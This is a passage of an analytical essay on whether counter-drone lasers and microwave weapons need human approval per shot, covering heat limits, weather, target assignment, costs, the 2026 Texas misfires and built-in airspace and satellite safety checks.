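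The team measured how long engagements took, how many targets the operators stopped, how much they trusted the aid, how easy they found it to use and how heavy their workload was. Ferro reported that operators with the aid were significantly faster, chose aimpoints more accurately and felt far less stressed. He also said people and software did better together than either did alone.

If that last result holds, it supports keeping a person in the engagement. In the drone raid, an operator who needed 3 seconds per approval, and worked on the next drone while the laser fired, could keep up with the laser. But the laboratory's account includes no times, error rates or workload scores, so it is not enough to judge whether 3 seconds is realistic.

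Another reason for caution is that only 26 people took part, and it's unclear from the account whether all of them worked both with and without the aid. Ferro's team also designed the aid it was testing. He says that he looked at the results from "20 or so different viewpoints" and that all of them showed a need for the aid, but these findings aren't independent because they all come from the same 26 people.

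The laboratory lists future experiments on a wider range of accuracy, unreasonable advice, displays of the aid's confidence, and a "fast accept" option for when that confidence is high. An operator might approve a bad suggestion under these conditions, which the study had yet to explore. Over-trust in automation would be hard to detect in an experiment where the advice was usually good.

### When an aiming aid starts to choose targets

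Holding a beam on a chosen spot is a servo task, in which a camera can measure the aiming error and a mirror can correct it within milliseconds. Automating this takes no decision away from the operator, who is too slow to do it by hand. The system will hold the beam as steadily on a friendly aircraft as on a hostile one, so someone still has to confirm that the target is the right one.

The software needs to know the type of drone to find the aimpoint, but the type can also become a reason to fire. Heath writes in *UAV Pose Estimation via Convolution Neural Networks*, a student poster from the US Naval Academy, that "classification determines whether the drone is friendly or hostile." The Reaper in the school's images is an American drone, so a US crew that recognised one would have a reason not to shoot. But the type often can't settle the question, because opposing armies fly the same commercial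 quadcopters and even perfect shape recognition can't tell whose they are.

The Naval Postgraduate School makes a similar leap. Its article is almost entirely about types, angles and aimpoints, yet it ends by suggesting that this kind of automation could make "determining friend or foe" more efficient. The experiments it describes did not test that. The survey *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (2025) likewise groups target recognition with tracking as things that deep learning improves in laser weapons.

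An aiming aid could gradually start choosing targets without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose engineers first give the software a library of drone types and their aimpoints. They naturally fill it with drones they expect to shoot at, so any match begins to look like evidence of a threat. Software trained on six types may also classify a seventh as whichever it most resembles, unless its designers have included an "unknown" category. Next, the screen marks an aimpoint on every object the software recognises. An operator under pressure will probably deal with the marked objects first, so the software now influences the order of fire. Then someone adds a button that accepts the type, the aimpoint and the shot together. The operator still presses it for each drone, so the weapon remains formally semi-autonomous, but the operator may have little left to judge.

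Some researchers want software to help with the decision itself. The National Interest's *How Artificial Intelligence Enables Lasers to be Weapons of the Future* describes a student team at the Naval Postgraduate School that drew up a conceptual design for an aid to laser engagement decisions. The article argues for combining people's intuition and adaptability with a machine's ability to process large amounts of data. Building such an aid is reasonable, but software's ability to hold a beam steady or find a wing in a picture is very weak evidence that the aid will give good advice on firing.

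The school's terms make it easy to confuse automated aiming with automated firing. It says automation would move the operator from "in-the-loop" to "on-the-loop". In debates about autonomous weapons, an operator "on the loop" usually supervises a weapon that can fire without further approval. The school mostly means that the operator would oversee the tracking instead of steering it by hand, and it calls the planned HELEX tracker semi-autonomous. An operator could be on the loop for aiming and still approve every shot.

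One way to keep the tasks apart is to show the operator the drone's type early, with a confidence score, and to keep the aimpoint off the screen until the operator has decided that the drone is a target. The type can help the operator work out who is flying the drone, and the laser's telescope may offer the best picture anyone has of it at long range. Running the aiming software only on objects the operator has already chosen would also separate the tasks, and it should add little delay because the school's model runs in real time. But it might be a worse arrangement, since the operator would have to choose without that evidence.

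## How power, heat and weather limit the shots

A laser has no missile cells to empty, but its shots are limited by the need to get rid of its own heat. A US Navy destroyer has 90 or 96 missile cells, and once its crew has fired its air-defence missiles, the ship may have to sail hundreds of miles to reload. The Congressional Research Service writes that a shipboard laser can fire "over and over, indefinitely", as long as it keeps working and the ship has fuel. ASPI likewise describes the magazines of directed-energy weapons with a stable power source as "effectively unlimited". If heat were not a limit, only dwell time and slow decisions would restrict how many drones a laser could stop, and the case for faster decisions would be strong.

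### The heat from one shot

If the 50-kilowatt laser from the drone raid, which has a dwell time of 5 seconds, turns 30% of its electricity into light, the other 70% becomes heat inside the weapon.

- Electrical power drawn: 50 kW ÷ 0.3 ≈ 167 kW
- Electricity used per shot: 167 kW × 5 s ≈ 833 kJ
- Energy leaving as light: 50 kW × 5 s = 250 kJ
- Waste heat: 833 kJ − 250 kJ = 583 kJ

The assumed efficiency is close to a published estimate. In *Advanced Cooling Methods for Naval Laser Directed Energy Weapons*, a study for Britain's defence laboratory, Hook and Dubey (2020) expected a laser of just under 100 kilowatts to put just under 200 kilowatts of heat into its ship, which implies an efficiency of about a third.

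The claim of an unlimited magazine is largely accurate as far as fuel is concerned. A diesel generator produces roughly 12 to 13 megajoules of electricity per litre, enough for about 15 of these shots.

Now suppose the cooling system can absorb 5 megajoules before the laser has to pause. Eight shots produce 4.7 megajoules of heat, and a ninth would exceed the limit. The weapon's magazine depth, the number of shots it can fire before it must be resupplied, recharged or cooled, is therefore eight. The table applies this limit to the drone raid, where the laser had 80 seconds to fire and needed 2 seconds between shots. The numbers in brackets show how many drones it stopped without the heat limit.

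| Laser and conditions | Machine decides, 0.5 s each | Person approves each, laser waits | Person approves each, overlapping with fire | One group approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kW, 5 s dwell | 8 (10) | 4 (4) | 7 (7) | 8 (11) |
| 125 kW, 2 s dwell | 8 (17) | 5 (5) | 7 (7) | 8 (20) |
| 50 kW in haze, 10 s dwell | 4 (6) | 3 (3) | 4 (5) | 4 (6) |

A person who approves each target while the laser fires at the previous one now stops only one drone fewer than a machine does, and in haze they stop the same number. Leaving the laser idle during each approval still reduces the number of drones stopped.

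The second row changes the most. Without a heat limit, a more powerful laser greatly strengthened the case for removing individual approvals. But 125 kilowatts for 2 seconds delivers the same 250 kilojoules of light as 50 kilowatts for 5 seconds and makes the same waste heat, so the stronger laser reaches its limit sooner, after about half a minute. Better efficiency would help more. At 40%, each shot would leave 375 kilojoules of heat and the weapon could fire 13 times.

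### Generators, energy storage and cooling

The 5-megajoule limit is an assumption, and how realistic it is depends mostly on what carries the laser. It also ignores heat that the cooling system removes during the raid. If the system removes 20 kilowatts continuously, the 50-kilowatt laser can fire all 11 shots that the 80 seconds allow. The 125-kilowatt laser can also fire 11, rather than the 20 it could fire with unlimited cooling. Once the heat store is full, either laser can fire about once every 29 seconds, which leaves a person plenty of time to consider each target. Emptying a full store takes a little over four minutes.

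A warship can sustain fire for much longer. Hook and Dubey estimated that an existing naval ship would have 100 kilowatts of spare cooling on a hot tropical day, when demand for cooling is highest. The 50-kilowatt laser produces an average of 83 kilowatts of heat in the drone raid, so such a ship could keep it firing indefinitely.

Hook and Dubey calculated how long a converted 35-cubic-metre tank could help cool a laser that produces 200 kilowatts of heat. A tank of cold water would last 21 minutes by itself, or 67 minutes with the ship's spare cooling. Packing the tank with wax, which absorbs heat as it melts, would extend that to more than ten hours. These figures come from design calculations rather than trials, but they suggest that a large ship with a modest laser may come close to the unlimited magazine that advocates describe. A vehicle can't carry such a tank because the water alone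 would weigh 35 tonnes, which is more than a laser-armed Army Stryker weighs.

A laser's duty cycle is the share of time it spends firing. Hook and Dubey compared cooling designs for unlimited firing with designs for a duty cycle of 20%, which would allow one 5-second shot every 25 seconds on average. The laser in the drone raid fires for 5 seconds out of every 7, a duty cycle of 71%. A weapon designed for 20% could sustain that rate only until its heat store filled.

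A laser also needs a lot of electricity suddenly. If a generator can't supply 167 kilowatts on demand, it can charge a battery between shots. In *Power System and Energy Storage Models for Laser Integration on Naval Platforms*, Gattozzi, Herbst and colleagues simulated such "energy magazines" on a destroyer, using batteries, flywheels and capacitors. In their battery model, the laser fires only on stored power and the ship recharges the battery when the beam is off.

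Researchers looked for the smallest energy store that could power a 125-kilowatt laser through 12 minutes of fighting, with about sixty 6-second shots and equal pauses between them. The lead-acid batteries weighed about 5 tonnes and the lithium-ion batteries about 550 kilograms. A smaller lead-acid set could not easily keep the laser's output steady after 160 seconds, although it still held more than two-thirds of its charge. At 30% efficiency, the sixty shots would also produce 105 megajoules of heat, 21 times the limit assumed here, so a small platform would probably reach its cooling limit long before its battery ran out.

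Larger lasers need more stored energy and give off more heat. A design summary from MIT (2024) calls for 200 kilowatt-hours of batteries to support a 300-kilowatt laser on a destroyer, enough for about 12 minutes of beam at 30% efficiency. It recommends nickel-zinc batteries because lithium-ion batteries, though more efficient, could start a fire that the crew would struggle to control. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon plans to increase laser power from about 150 to 500 kilowatts between 2025 and 2030 while making the weapons smaller and lighter. At 30% efficiency, a 500-kilowatt laser would give off more than a megawatt of heat while firing. *Power Generation and Storage for Directed Energy Systems*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, lists low efficiency and heat among the main obstacles to higher power.

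Some ships have little spare electricity for a laser. Rear Admiral Ron Boxall said in 2019 that a new radar had used up the spare power on the newest version of the Navy's standard destroyer. To add a 60-kilowatt laser, the Navy would have to remove something or manage the ship's power very aggressively.

Manufacturers' figures for magazine depth are hard to compare unless they come with the conditions assumed. ASPI quotes the maker of the Australian Apollo laser as promising more than 200 shots on internal power and continuous fire on an external supply. At the advertised 20 drones a minute, 200 shots would last ten minutes. A buyer would want to know whether the cooling lasts as long, and what dwell time and weather the maker assumed.

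### Rain, fog, dust and heated air

Bad weather makes each shot take longer and reduces the number of shots a laser can fire. Water vapour, salt, dust and smoke absorb some of the laser's light and scatter more of it. If haze halves the light that reaches the drone, the dwell time doubles to 10 seconds and the heat per shot also doubles. This is why the weapon in the table's last row can fire only four shots. If the light halves again, it can fire only two.

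Designers can choose wavelengths that water vapour absorbs less, but rain and fog still block the beam. The Congressional Research Service warns that lasers may work poorly or not at all in these conditions. Changing who authorises fire would not help then, and the crew would need another weapon.

Turbulence spreads and shakes the beam, and the mirrors that correct for it work less well when the air is very disturbed.

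Thermal blooming occurs when a laser beam warms the air it passes through. The warm air expands, and the thinner air bends light outwards like a weak lens, so the spot on the target grows and the dwell time rises. Wind carries the warm air away. A breeze of 5 metres a second replaces the air in a 10-centimetre beam every fiftieth of a second. Following a target across the sky also moves the beam into fresh air, which is why missiles flying straight at the laser are harder to stop. Blooming gets worse as power rises, so doubling a laser's power may not halve its dwell time.

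All these effects make it harder to size a weapon's battery. *MODELING ENERGY STORAGE REQUIREMENTS FOR HIGH-ENERGY LASERS ON NAVY SHIPS*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, simulated the dwell times needed against cruise missiles, drones and small boats under varying visibility, air temperature and sea temperature. The same approach would make sense for magazine depth, which a manufacturer could give as a range across typical weather instead of a single number.

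### What microwaves do differently

High-power microwave weapons avoid some of these limits. They transmit in short pulses that take up only a tiny part of each second, which keeps the heat down, and at the frequencies they commonly use, rain and haze weaken the beam much less than a laser's. But the wide beam that lets one burst affect many drones also spreads its energy thinly. Doubling either the distance to the target or the width of the beam cuts the energy arriving on each square metre to a quarter.

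The effect also depends heavily on the target. Khalil, Wang and Choi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Performance Modeling of High-Power Microwave Counter-UAV Engagements*, modelled a weapon sending 1,000 pulses a second at drones about a kilometre away. Each pulse had about a 40% chance of working against a vulnerable drone, and the chance that at least one had worked passed 99% within a tenth of a second. When the drone's electronics could take ten times as much energy per pulse before becoming likely to fail, the chance per pulse fell to about 0.02%, and the cumulative chance after a full second was only about 20%.

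By the same calculation, the tougher drone would need about 21 seconds of exposure to reach 99%. This is probably optimistic, because the calculation treats each pulse as an independent chance. Shielding that has stopped a thousand pulses will probably stop the next thousand. Khalil and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption overstates the weapon's effectiveness when conditions barely change from one pulse to the next.

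A more basic weakness is that Khalil and colleagues checked the model against simulations that used the same assumptions, not against tests on drones, and took the failure thresholds from earlier literature. The published numbers are also inconsistent. Putting the paper's baseline values into its own formula gives a pulse energy several hundred thousand times too small to reach even the vulnerable drone's threshold. The percentages are therefore poor evidence of what any real weapon can do. The general pattern, that distance and shielding matter far more than small pointing errors, is much more plausible.

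The main difficulty for the person deciding whether to fire is that radar doesn't show a drone's shielding. A microwave burst may stop nine drones in a formation and leave the tenth flying, so the crew has to keep another weapon ready. Sayler, DiMascio and colleagues (2024) add in *Department of Defense Directed Energy Weapons* that the beam could disable unshielded civilian equipment, and that commanders must shield friendly systems or keep them out of range.

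### Which target gets the beam

Because time and shots are limited, a person or a machine has to decide which targets the laser engages. Suppose a laser needs 7 seconds per drone, and three drones will get past it in 7, 14 and 15 seconds. It can stop only two. If it always takes the nearest drone first, it stops the first two and lets the third through, even if the third is heading for the ammunition store.

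Adding other weapons increases the number of ways to assign targets. A base with a laser, a microwave weapon and a missile launcher can divide 12 targets among them in more than half a million ways, not counting the order of fire. Each choice affects the next, because a missile fired now is not available later and a laser that has just fired is hotter.

Researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Naeem, Masood and colleagues (2009) write in *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* that the time needed to find the best assignment grows rapidly with the number of weapons and threats. They argue that operators under stress may miss good solutions, and that software handling one target at a time performs poorly against several at once. Their program ranks the threats, matches each one to a defended site, and then assigns it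 to a weapon there. Each weapon can have one target locked and one waiting.

Most practical methods for assigning weapons to targets find a good answer without guaranteeing the best one. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026) cites earlier methods modelled on genetic evolution, bee colonies and schools of fish.

The situation also changes during the attack. The software in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) scores each attacker by how critical it is, considers only the interceptors that can reach it within a short time window, and repeats the assignment for the next window.

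Software suits this work because it can compare thousands of combinations and repeat the comparison whenever a drone turns, which a person can't do during a raid. But the result depends on values that people have to supply. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) describes software trained in simulation to choose which drone to engage first. The simulated site has three protected zones, which the researchers valued at 2, 5 and 10, and the software tries to limit damage to the most valuable. At a real base, a commander would have to decide whether a hospital is worth more than a radar, and could do so days before an attack.

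### Peterkin's uncomfortable choices

Frank Peterkin, then the Pentagon's principal director for directed energy, described in January 2024 how this problem affects commanders. In his main example, reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s directed energy guru sees ‘uncomfortable choices’ ahead for military commanders*, a commander who would normally launch a missile at a distant threat might instead have to let the threat come closer, trust the laser to stop it, and save the missile for something else.

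Suppose a base has a laser and two remaining interceptor missiles. Two drones are approaching, and two cruise missiles may follow. An interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping a drone or a cruise missile. The laser has an 80% chance of stopping a drone but can't stop a cruise missile. The base can fire at each target only once.

If the commander uses the interceptors on the drones, an average of 0.2 drones get through, but both cruise missiles will hit if they come. If the laser takes the drones, an average of 0.4 drones get through, and the interceptors let through an average of only 0.2 cruise missiles if they come. When every hit does equal damage, saving the interceptors is better once the chance of a cruise missile attack exceeds about 11%. If the drones are heading for a barracks and the commander counts each drone hit as five times as bad as a missile hit, that threshold rises to 56%.

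Software can do this arithmetic instantly, but it can't determine how much worse a hit on the barracks would be, and its estimate of the chance of a second attack may be no better than an intelligence officer's. The 80% would have to come from testing. Peterkin said that a command system needs data on what the weapon would do to a given target, or at least assumptions based on similar targets. The system also has to establish what the target is, where it is going, when it will arrive, and whether the laser or another weapon should take the shot. He called this early part of the decision one of the biggest challenges.

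Waiting for the laser also leaves less time to recover from a failure. The slower sea-skimming missile in the earlier example spends about 17 seconds within the laser's range. If the laser spends 5 seconds on it and the crew needs 2 more to see that it is still flying, fewer than 10 seconds remain. A person who took 10 seconds to approve an interceptor would be too late. But the crew could decide before the laser fires to launch an interceptor if the laser fails. That decision concerns one identified missile, and the crew may have more than a minute to make it.

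Peterkin expected lasers to counter cruise missiles first, especially from the side, and ballistic and hypersonic missiles only after 2030. He said early identification and coordination between defensive weapons would matter more against those faster, less predictable missiles. Software would then have to produce its recommendations sooner, though a commander could still set the priorities beforehand.

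### Cheap shots and expensive weapons

The Navy estimated in 2021 that a shot would cost $1.15 with a 60-kilowatt laser and $9.20 with a 480-kilowatt one. ASPI compares such costs with up to $4 million for a Patriot interceptor, which defenders have fired at drones costing $20,000. But in the same estimate, the Navy priced a 60-kilowatt shipboard laser at about $100 million and a 250-kilowatt one at up to $200 million. Other shipboard weapon systems cost $70 million to $150 million before installation.

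Whether a $100 million laser saves money depends on what it replaces. If each successful shot saves a $4 million missile, the laser pays for itself after 25 shots. If each saves a $100,000 interceptor, it takes 1,000. The Navy's whole surface fleet fired nearly 400 munitions in 15 months in the Red Sea, so a laser on a single ship might never make enough successful shots to recover its cost. Land-based lasers look cheaper, since the Army's September order comes to less than $18 million each. Repairs add to the cost, and Sayler and colleagues note that they typically require a specialised clean room.

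A laser that fails to stop an attack can lose more than it saves in missiles. General Erik Kurilla, then head of US Central Command, told lawmakers in 2024 that he would love to have lasers that spared his expensive missiles, but that a hit on a $2 billion ship with 300 sailors would be worse than firing a missile. If relying on the laser raises the chance of losing that ship by one percentage point, the expected loss rises by $20 million, the price of five $4 million missiles, not counting the crew.

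Cheap laser shots might also make commanders quicker to fire, because they no longer have a missile's price as a reason to ask whether a doubtful object is worth shooting at. Sayler and colleagues make a related point when they suggest that microwave weapons could be attractive in situations "short of war" because they do little physical damage. Reversible effects such as dazzling could make firing seem even less serious.

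Price may not restrain people much. The crew of the USS Gettysburg fired expensive missiles at a friendly fighter, and a mistaken shot does the same harm to people and equipment whatever the weapon. During a large raid, each laser shot also uses time and cooling that may be needed for another target. The argument that price encourages restraint seems strongest for a lone unidentified drone in peacetime, when the laser is cool and there are no other targets. A commander who would never have fired a missile at that drone might fire a laser at it, even with several minutes available to find out whose it was.

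## Identifying the target and clearing the beam's path

In February 2026, US government crews in Texas twice fired a laser at objects they took for hostile drones. The first was reportedly a party balloon, and the second was another government agency's drone. The Trump administration treats both incidents as classified, and public accounts conflict on basic points, but slow human decisions don't appear to have caused either incident.

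### A party balloon near El Paso

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, fired the first shot near Fort Bliss, an Army base at El Paso. The Pentagon had lent CBP the laser. An official quoted in Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) said the Pentagon had also given permission to shoot down a suspected Mexican cartel drone.

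Late on Tuesday 10 February, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, ordered the airspace around El Paso closed for ten days but reopened it within hours. By then airlines had cancelled 14 flights, and medical flights had diverted to an airport 45 miles away. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) puts the laser shot some days before the closure, while DroneXL (2026) dates it to 10 February. Military Times (2026) dates the closure to 18 February, which must be wrong, because other outlets were reporting it a week earlier.

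Accounts also conflict over whether the laser hit anything. The official quoted by Michigan Public said that CBP had shot down the object, which now appeared to be a Mylar balloon. Two sources told ABC News that the laser had brought down an object, and one of them called it a balloon. DroneXL reports that CNN's source counted four balloons and that CBS confirmed at least one. But the Associated Press story *‘Our heads are exploding’* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reported that "nothing was hit", which perhaps meant that no drone was hit. Most of the accounts point to at least one balloon, though they rest on anonymous sources.

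In the administration's first explanation, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed the closure on a cartel drone and wrote that "the threat has been neutralized". Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, said this was not what Congress had heard. *U.S. Military Uses New Laser Technology to Down 'Cartel-Linked' Drones* (Llanos, 2026) reports that in August, US Northern Command called a later strike the first by a high-energy laser on cartel-linked drones. If that is right, the February laser didn't hit a cartel drone.

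The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser's safety on 20 February, but CBP fired it before they met, according to The Week's *El Paso airspace closure tied to FAA-Pentagon standoff*. A letter from Senator Duckworth's office (2026) describes the dispute that followed. The FAA said that the Pentagon had not supplied the data for a safety assessment. Mark Ditlevson, a Pentagon nominee, told senators that coordination had gone on for 14 months and that the law didn't require the FAA's approval. Duckworth answered that the same law requires the two agencies to assess the risk to the airspace first. Ditlevson and Duckworth could both be right about the law, since a duty to assess the risk together doesn't give the FAA a veto. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said in a closed briefing that the operation "was not well coordinated". Bedford had himself closed the airspace without alerting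 the White House, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department.

### A government drone near Fort Hancock

About two weeks later, the military shot down a drone with a laser near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles south-east of El Paso. The drone belonged to CBP, which had launched it without notifying the military's border task force, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). Military Times dates the shot to Wednesday 25 February, while Funk and Toropin date it to Thursday 26 February.

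Nobody disputes that this shot hit the drone. OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the three agencies called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace, far from commercial flights. The FAA closed a smaller area this time, without affecting airlines. Flying's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure* cites a New York Times report that the FAA had approved neither use of the laser.

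### Would faster decisions have helped?

At El Paso, the crew apparently misidentified the object, and the agencies had not agreed on how to use the laser safely. The lack of agreement alone would probably have closed the airspace, because the FAA objected to firing an unassessed laser near an airport, whatever the target. At Fort Hancock, CBP knew whose drone it was, but poor coordination meant the soldiers didn't, so they misidentified it.

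In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell says that leaders of all three agencies acknowledged serious failures between them at a classified briefing on 4 March. Cantwell and Duckworth are Democrats with a political reason to criticise the administration, but Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, also said that coordination "fell far below what should have happened". Duffy denied that poor communication had caused the trouble at El Paso.

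Time was probably not short in either case. A balloon drifting at 5 metres a second would take more than 13 minutes to cross the 4 kilometres in the earlier drone raid. Stone (2026), in *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*, reports that cartels near the border mostly use drones to watch people or drop drugs. Another minute of checking would therefore usually do little harm. The crews may have feared an attack, since cartels deeper inside Mexico have dropped explosives from drones. Even so, a machine deciding a second or two faster would not have helped them work out whose drone it was.

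With the same information, an automatic system would probably have shot down the CBP drone sooner, removing the last chance for someone to recognise it. It might have done better with the balloon, because software can compare an object's path with the wind, and an object that drifts exactly with the wind is unlikely to have motors. But software without that test could have fired at every balloon in the bunch.

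The cases are weak evidence for human approval either way, since people presumably authorised both shots and both were mistakes. It would have helped more to automate the safeguards, by keeping the laser off until the FAA's clearance was on file and checking each target against a shared list of government flights. An automatic refusal to fire needs far less proof than an automatic shot, at least where letting a drone go would do little harm.

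### Where the beam goes after the target

The beam's path has to be clear well beyond the target, because a laser beam that misses or burns through its target continues until something blocks it or it spreads too thin to do harm. A stray bullet, by comparison, falls to the ground within a few kilometres.

The laser's maker plays down this danger. AeroVironment's *Can a Laser Weapon Operate Safely in Civilian Airspace?* (2026) compares the beam to an hourglass, narrowest at the target, and says its intensity falls about tenfold within a few hundred metres beyond that point. That is plausible for a close target, but the intensity falls much more slowly beyond a distant one, because the beam narrows and spreads more gently. If a 30-centimetre mirror focuses light to a 2-centimetre spot one kilometre away, the intensity falls tenfold in about 200 metres. With a 10-centimetre spot at 5 kilometres,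 as in the earlier examples, the same drop takes more than 4 kilometres.

A laser can endanger eyes at much greater distances than it can damage metal. The 50-kilowatt laser in those examples puts about 380 watts on each square centimetre of the target. Safety limits for the near-infrared light of such lasers are around 0.005 watts per square centimetre for exposures of ten seconds or more. To fall to that level, the beam would have to spread to nearly 30 metres across, which would take hundreds of kilometres in clear air. The light is invisible, so a pilot has no reason to look away. The Week quotes a Wall Street Journal report that high-powered lasers can temporarily blind or distract pilots, particularly during take-off and landing.

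A high-power microwave beam also continues past its target, and because the beam is wide, the clearance check has to cover a larger area of sky.

### The White Sands tests

On 7 and 8 March, the Pentagon, the FAA and about half a dozen other agencies tested the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser at White Sands Missile Range. According to DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026), they mainly wanted to learn what the beam does to an airliner and whether the laser shuts itself off when an aircraft is in its path.

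For the first, testers fired at the grounded fuselage of a Boeing 767 for up to eight seconds at the laser's maximum effective range. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said the beam caused no structural damage. This is reassuring about distant airliners, but at half the distance the beam would be at least four times as intense. The task force's deputy director, Colonel Scott McLellan, said testers had fired from various distances, but the agencies did not release the results. The undamaged fuselage also doesn't show that the beam is safe for pilots' eyes, although Army Technology (2026) reports that the test informed an analysis of aircrew eye safety.

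To answer the second question, officials flew several aircraft behind simulated targets. The laser's safety system detected the aircraft through ADS-B, the signal they use to broadcast their position, and stopped the operator from firing. The system also shut the laser down unexpectedly while it was tracking a target without firing. Testers found that a plane unrelated to the test, approaching Albuquerque and far out of the beam's reach, had crossed within one degree of the line of sight. McLellan called this the "tipping point" of the evaluation.

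The unplanned shutdown is good evidence that the safety system works on an aircraft that is broadcasting, but it also shows that caution reduces the time available for firing. At 100 kilometres, one degree is about 1.7 kilometres wide, which an airliner flying at 250 metres a second takes 7 seconds to cross. The laser needed the same amount of time to deal with one drone in the drone raid. Near a busy airport, a system that ignores distance could block many shots that would endanger nobody.

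Before the White Sands tests, a defence official told DefenseScoop that the laser would engage only targets that were "clearly known" and positively identified. The tests therefore covered whether a laser can avoid an airliner it has detected. They did not cover the problem behind the mistakes in Texas, which was whether a crew can tell a cartel's drone from a balloon or a colleague's drone.

### The agreement and the five-base trial

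On 10 April, the two agencies announced a safety agreement. The FAA (2026) said proper controls were in place and the laser did not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft". The Pentagon promised to keep coordinating its use of the laser with the FAA. A task force spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the framework would apply from the start to any counter-drone system used in the United States, but declined to release the text. Notification is what went wrong in February, and without the text outsiders can't check who must notify whom or how quickly.

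The military used the same laser to shoot down three drones in Texas's Rio Grande Valley in late August, Stone reports. The military did not make clear whether this happened over American or Mexican territory. A beam aimed south would continue over Mexico, where the FAA does not run the airspace. By early September the total had reached 11 in under two weeks, and officials told CBS News that drone activity at the border had fallen by 75%. The laser may have caused the drop, or cartels may have temporarily flown elsewhere. The number of drones shot down also doesn't measure how well the military identified them.

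The Pentagon's counter-drone pilot programme will be a longer trial at five bases, and War Department's *Site Selections Announced for Directed-Energy Counter-Drone Program* (2026) lists them:

- Fort Bliss, Texas
- Fort Huachuca, Arizona
- Naval Base Kitsap, Washington
- Grand Forks Air Force Base, North Dakota
- Whiteman Air Force Base, Missouri

The announcement allowed 180 days to settle plans with base commanders, and operations were to begin later in 2026. Scoles reports that operators will give feedback to shape doctrine and training, and that the trial will help the military coordinate with the FAA. In *Pentagon counter-drone task force announces pilot program to get directed energy systems* (2026), an FAA spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the agency was working closely with the Pentagon on airspace safety.

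Fort Bliss is the most significant choice of site because one of these lasers has already caused a city's airport to close there. The trial could provide important figures missing from the case for machine-speed decisions: how long identification and approval take, how often the safety system blocks a shot, and how many objects that first look hostile turn out not to be. The task force's published aims don't commit it to releasing these figures.

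### Clearing a shot with satellite operators

Any laser aimed at a drone overhead also points towards space, where it could accidentally illuminate a satellite. The US military manages this risk through a small office called the Laser Clearinghouse. According to Volio's *Laser tagged*, a laser team submits its location, the start and end times, and the part of the sky where it will point. The office then compares these with satellite orbits and returns the time windows in which the team may fire. Engineers call this method predictive avoidance, and the Clearinghouse was still due to teach it at a directed-energy conference in December 2025, according to DEPS's *Laser Deconfliction* (2025).

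Some lasers don't need a window for each shot. DoD's *Management of Laser Illumination of Objects in Space* (2016) sorts lasers into three categories by risk. Lasers in the first category are exempt. Users of lasers in the second must notify the responsible command before firing, and users of those in the third must also coordinate with it. The command can also grant waivers for specified activities and periods.

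Requesting a window suits a planned test but works badly for a drone that appears without warning. The 2016 instruction therefore called for "deployable, mobile, and decentralized" software that could keep up with operations. In practice, that means giving the weapon its own copy of the satellite data. Satellites suit this approach because their orbits are predictable, so a computer can work out the closed periods in advance.

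The growing number of satellites makes the task harder. NOIRLab, a US astronomy centre, reports that communication constellations in low orbit account for more than half of active satellites and are causing problems for observatories that use lasers under the Pentagon's rules. A weapon might lose fewer shots than those problems suggest. If 10,000 satellites were spread evenly around the Earth at a height of 550 kilometres, and the laser had to stay half a degree away from each, fewer than 1 in 100 five-second shots straight up would conflict with a satellite. At 10 degrees above the horizon, where the beam crosses the satellites' orbits at a slant, about 1 in 15 would. Most of those conflicts would last only seconds, so software could briefly delay the shot instead of cancelling it.

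### Building the check into the weapon

AeroVironment says that when the operator presses the fire button, its laser already checks that the beam points away from protected zones, that it has locked onto the target and that its parts are working. If any check fails, the laser doesn't fire. The command system, which combines data from radar, transponders and other sensors, can also block the shot when a protected aircraft is nearby. The company says its team has engaged more than a thousand drones in tests without incident. Even if those tests were typical of real operations, that record would still be compatible with an accident rate of about 3 in 1,000 engagements.

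The check has to continue throughout the dwell time because aircraft keep moving while the laser fires. An airliner travelling at 250 metres a second moves 1.25 kilometres in a five-second dwell. At 20 kilometres, that is more than three degrees across the laser's view. The software has to predict the aircraft's path and cut the beam if the aircraft turns towards it. A machine should make this decision alone, since an operator watching the target may not notice the aircraft.

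A check for aircraft in the beam's path can miss one if the position data are old. An aircraft may be 0.7 degrees from where the screen shows it if its last reported position is one second old, and 7 degrees away if the report is ten seconds old. The safety margin should therefore grow with the age of the data, and the laser should stay off if the data stop arriving. The system also needs radar, because some aircraft don't broadcast their position, and a map of hills, buildings and people for shots close to the ground.

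### What software would need to identify a target

The data used to clear the beam's path can also identify some objects. A transponder signal that matches a radar track is strong evidence of an ordinary aircraft. A missing signal is weak evidence of anything, because small drones generally don't carry the transponders that airliners do. Software that treated a missing signal as a sign of hostility would fire at hobbyists' drones, police drones and balloons.

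A register of friendly drones would fill part of the gap. Each agency would enter its flights before launch, and the weapon would compare every track with the entries. At Fort Hancock, this would have worked only if CBP had entered its flight, which it had not told the military about. The weapon therefore can't treat an unlisted drone as hostile by default. The register also has to update quickly when a drone launches early or strays from its route.

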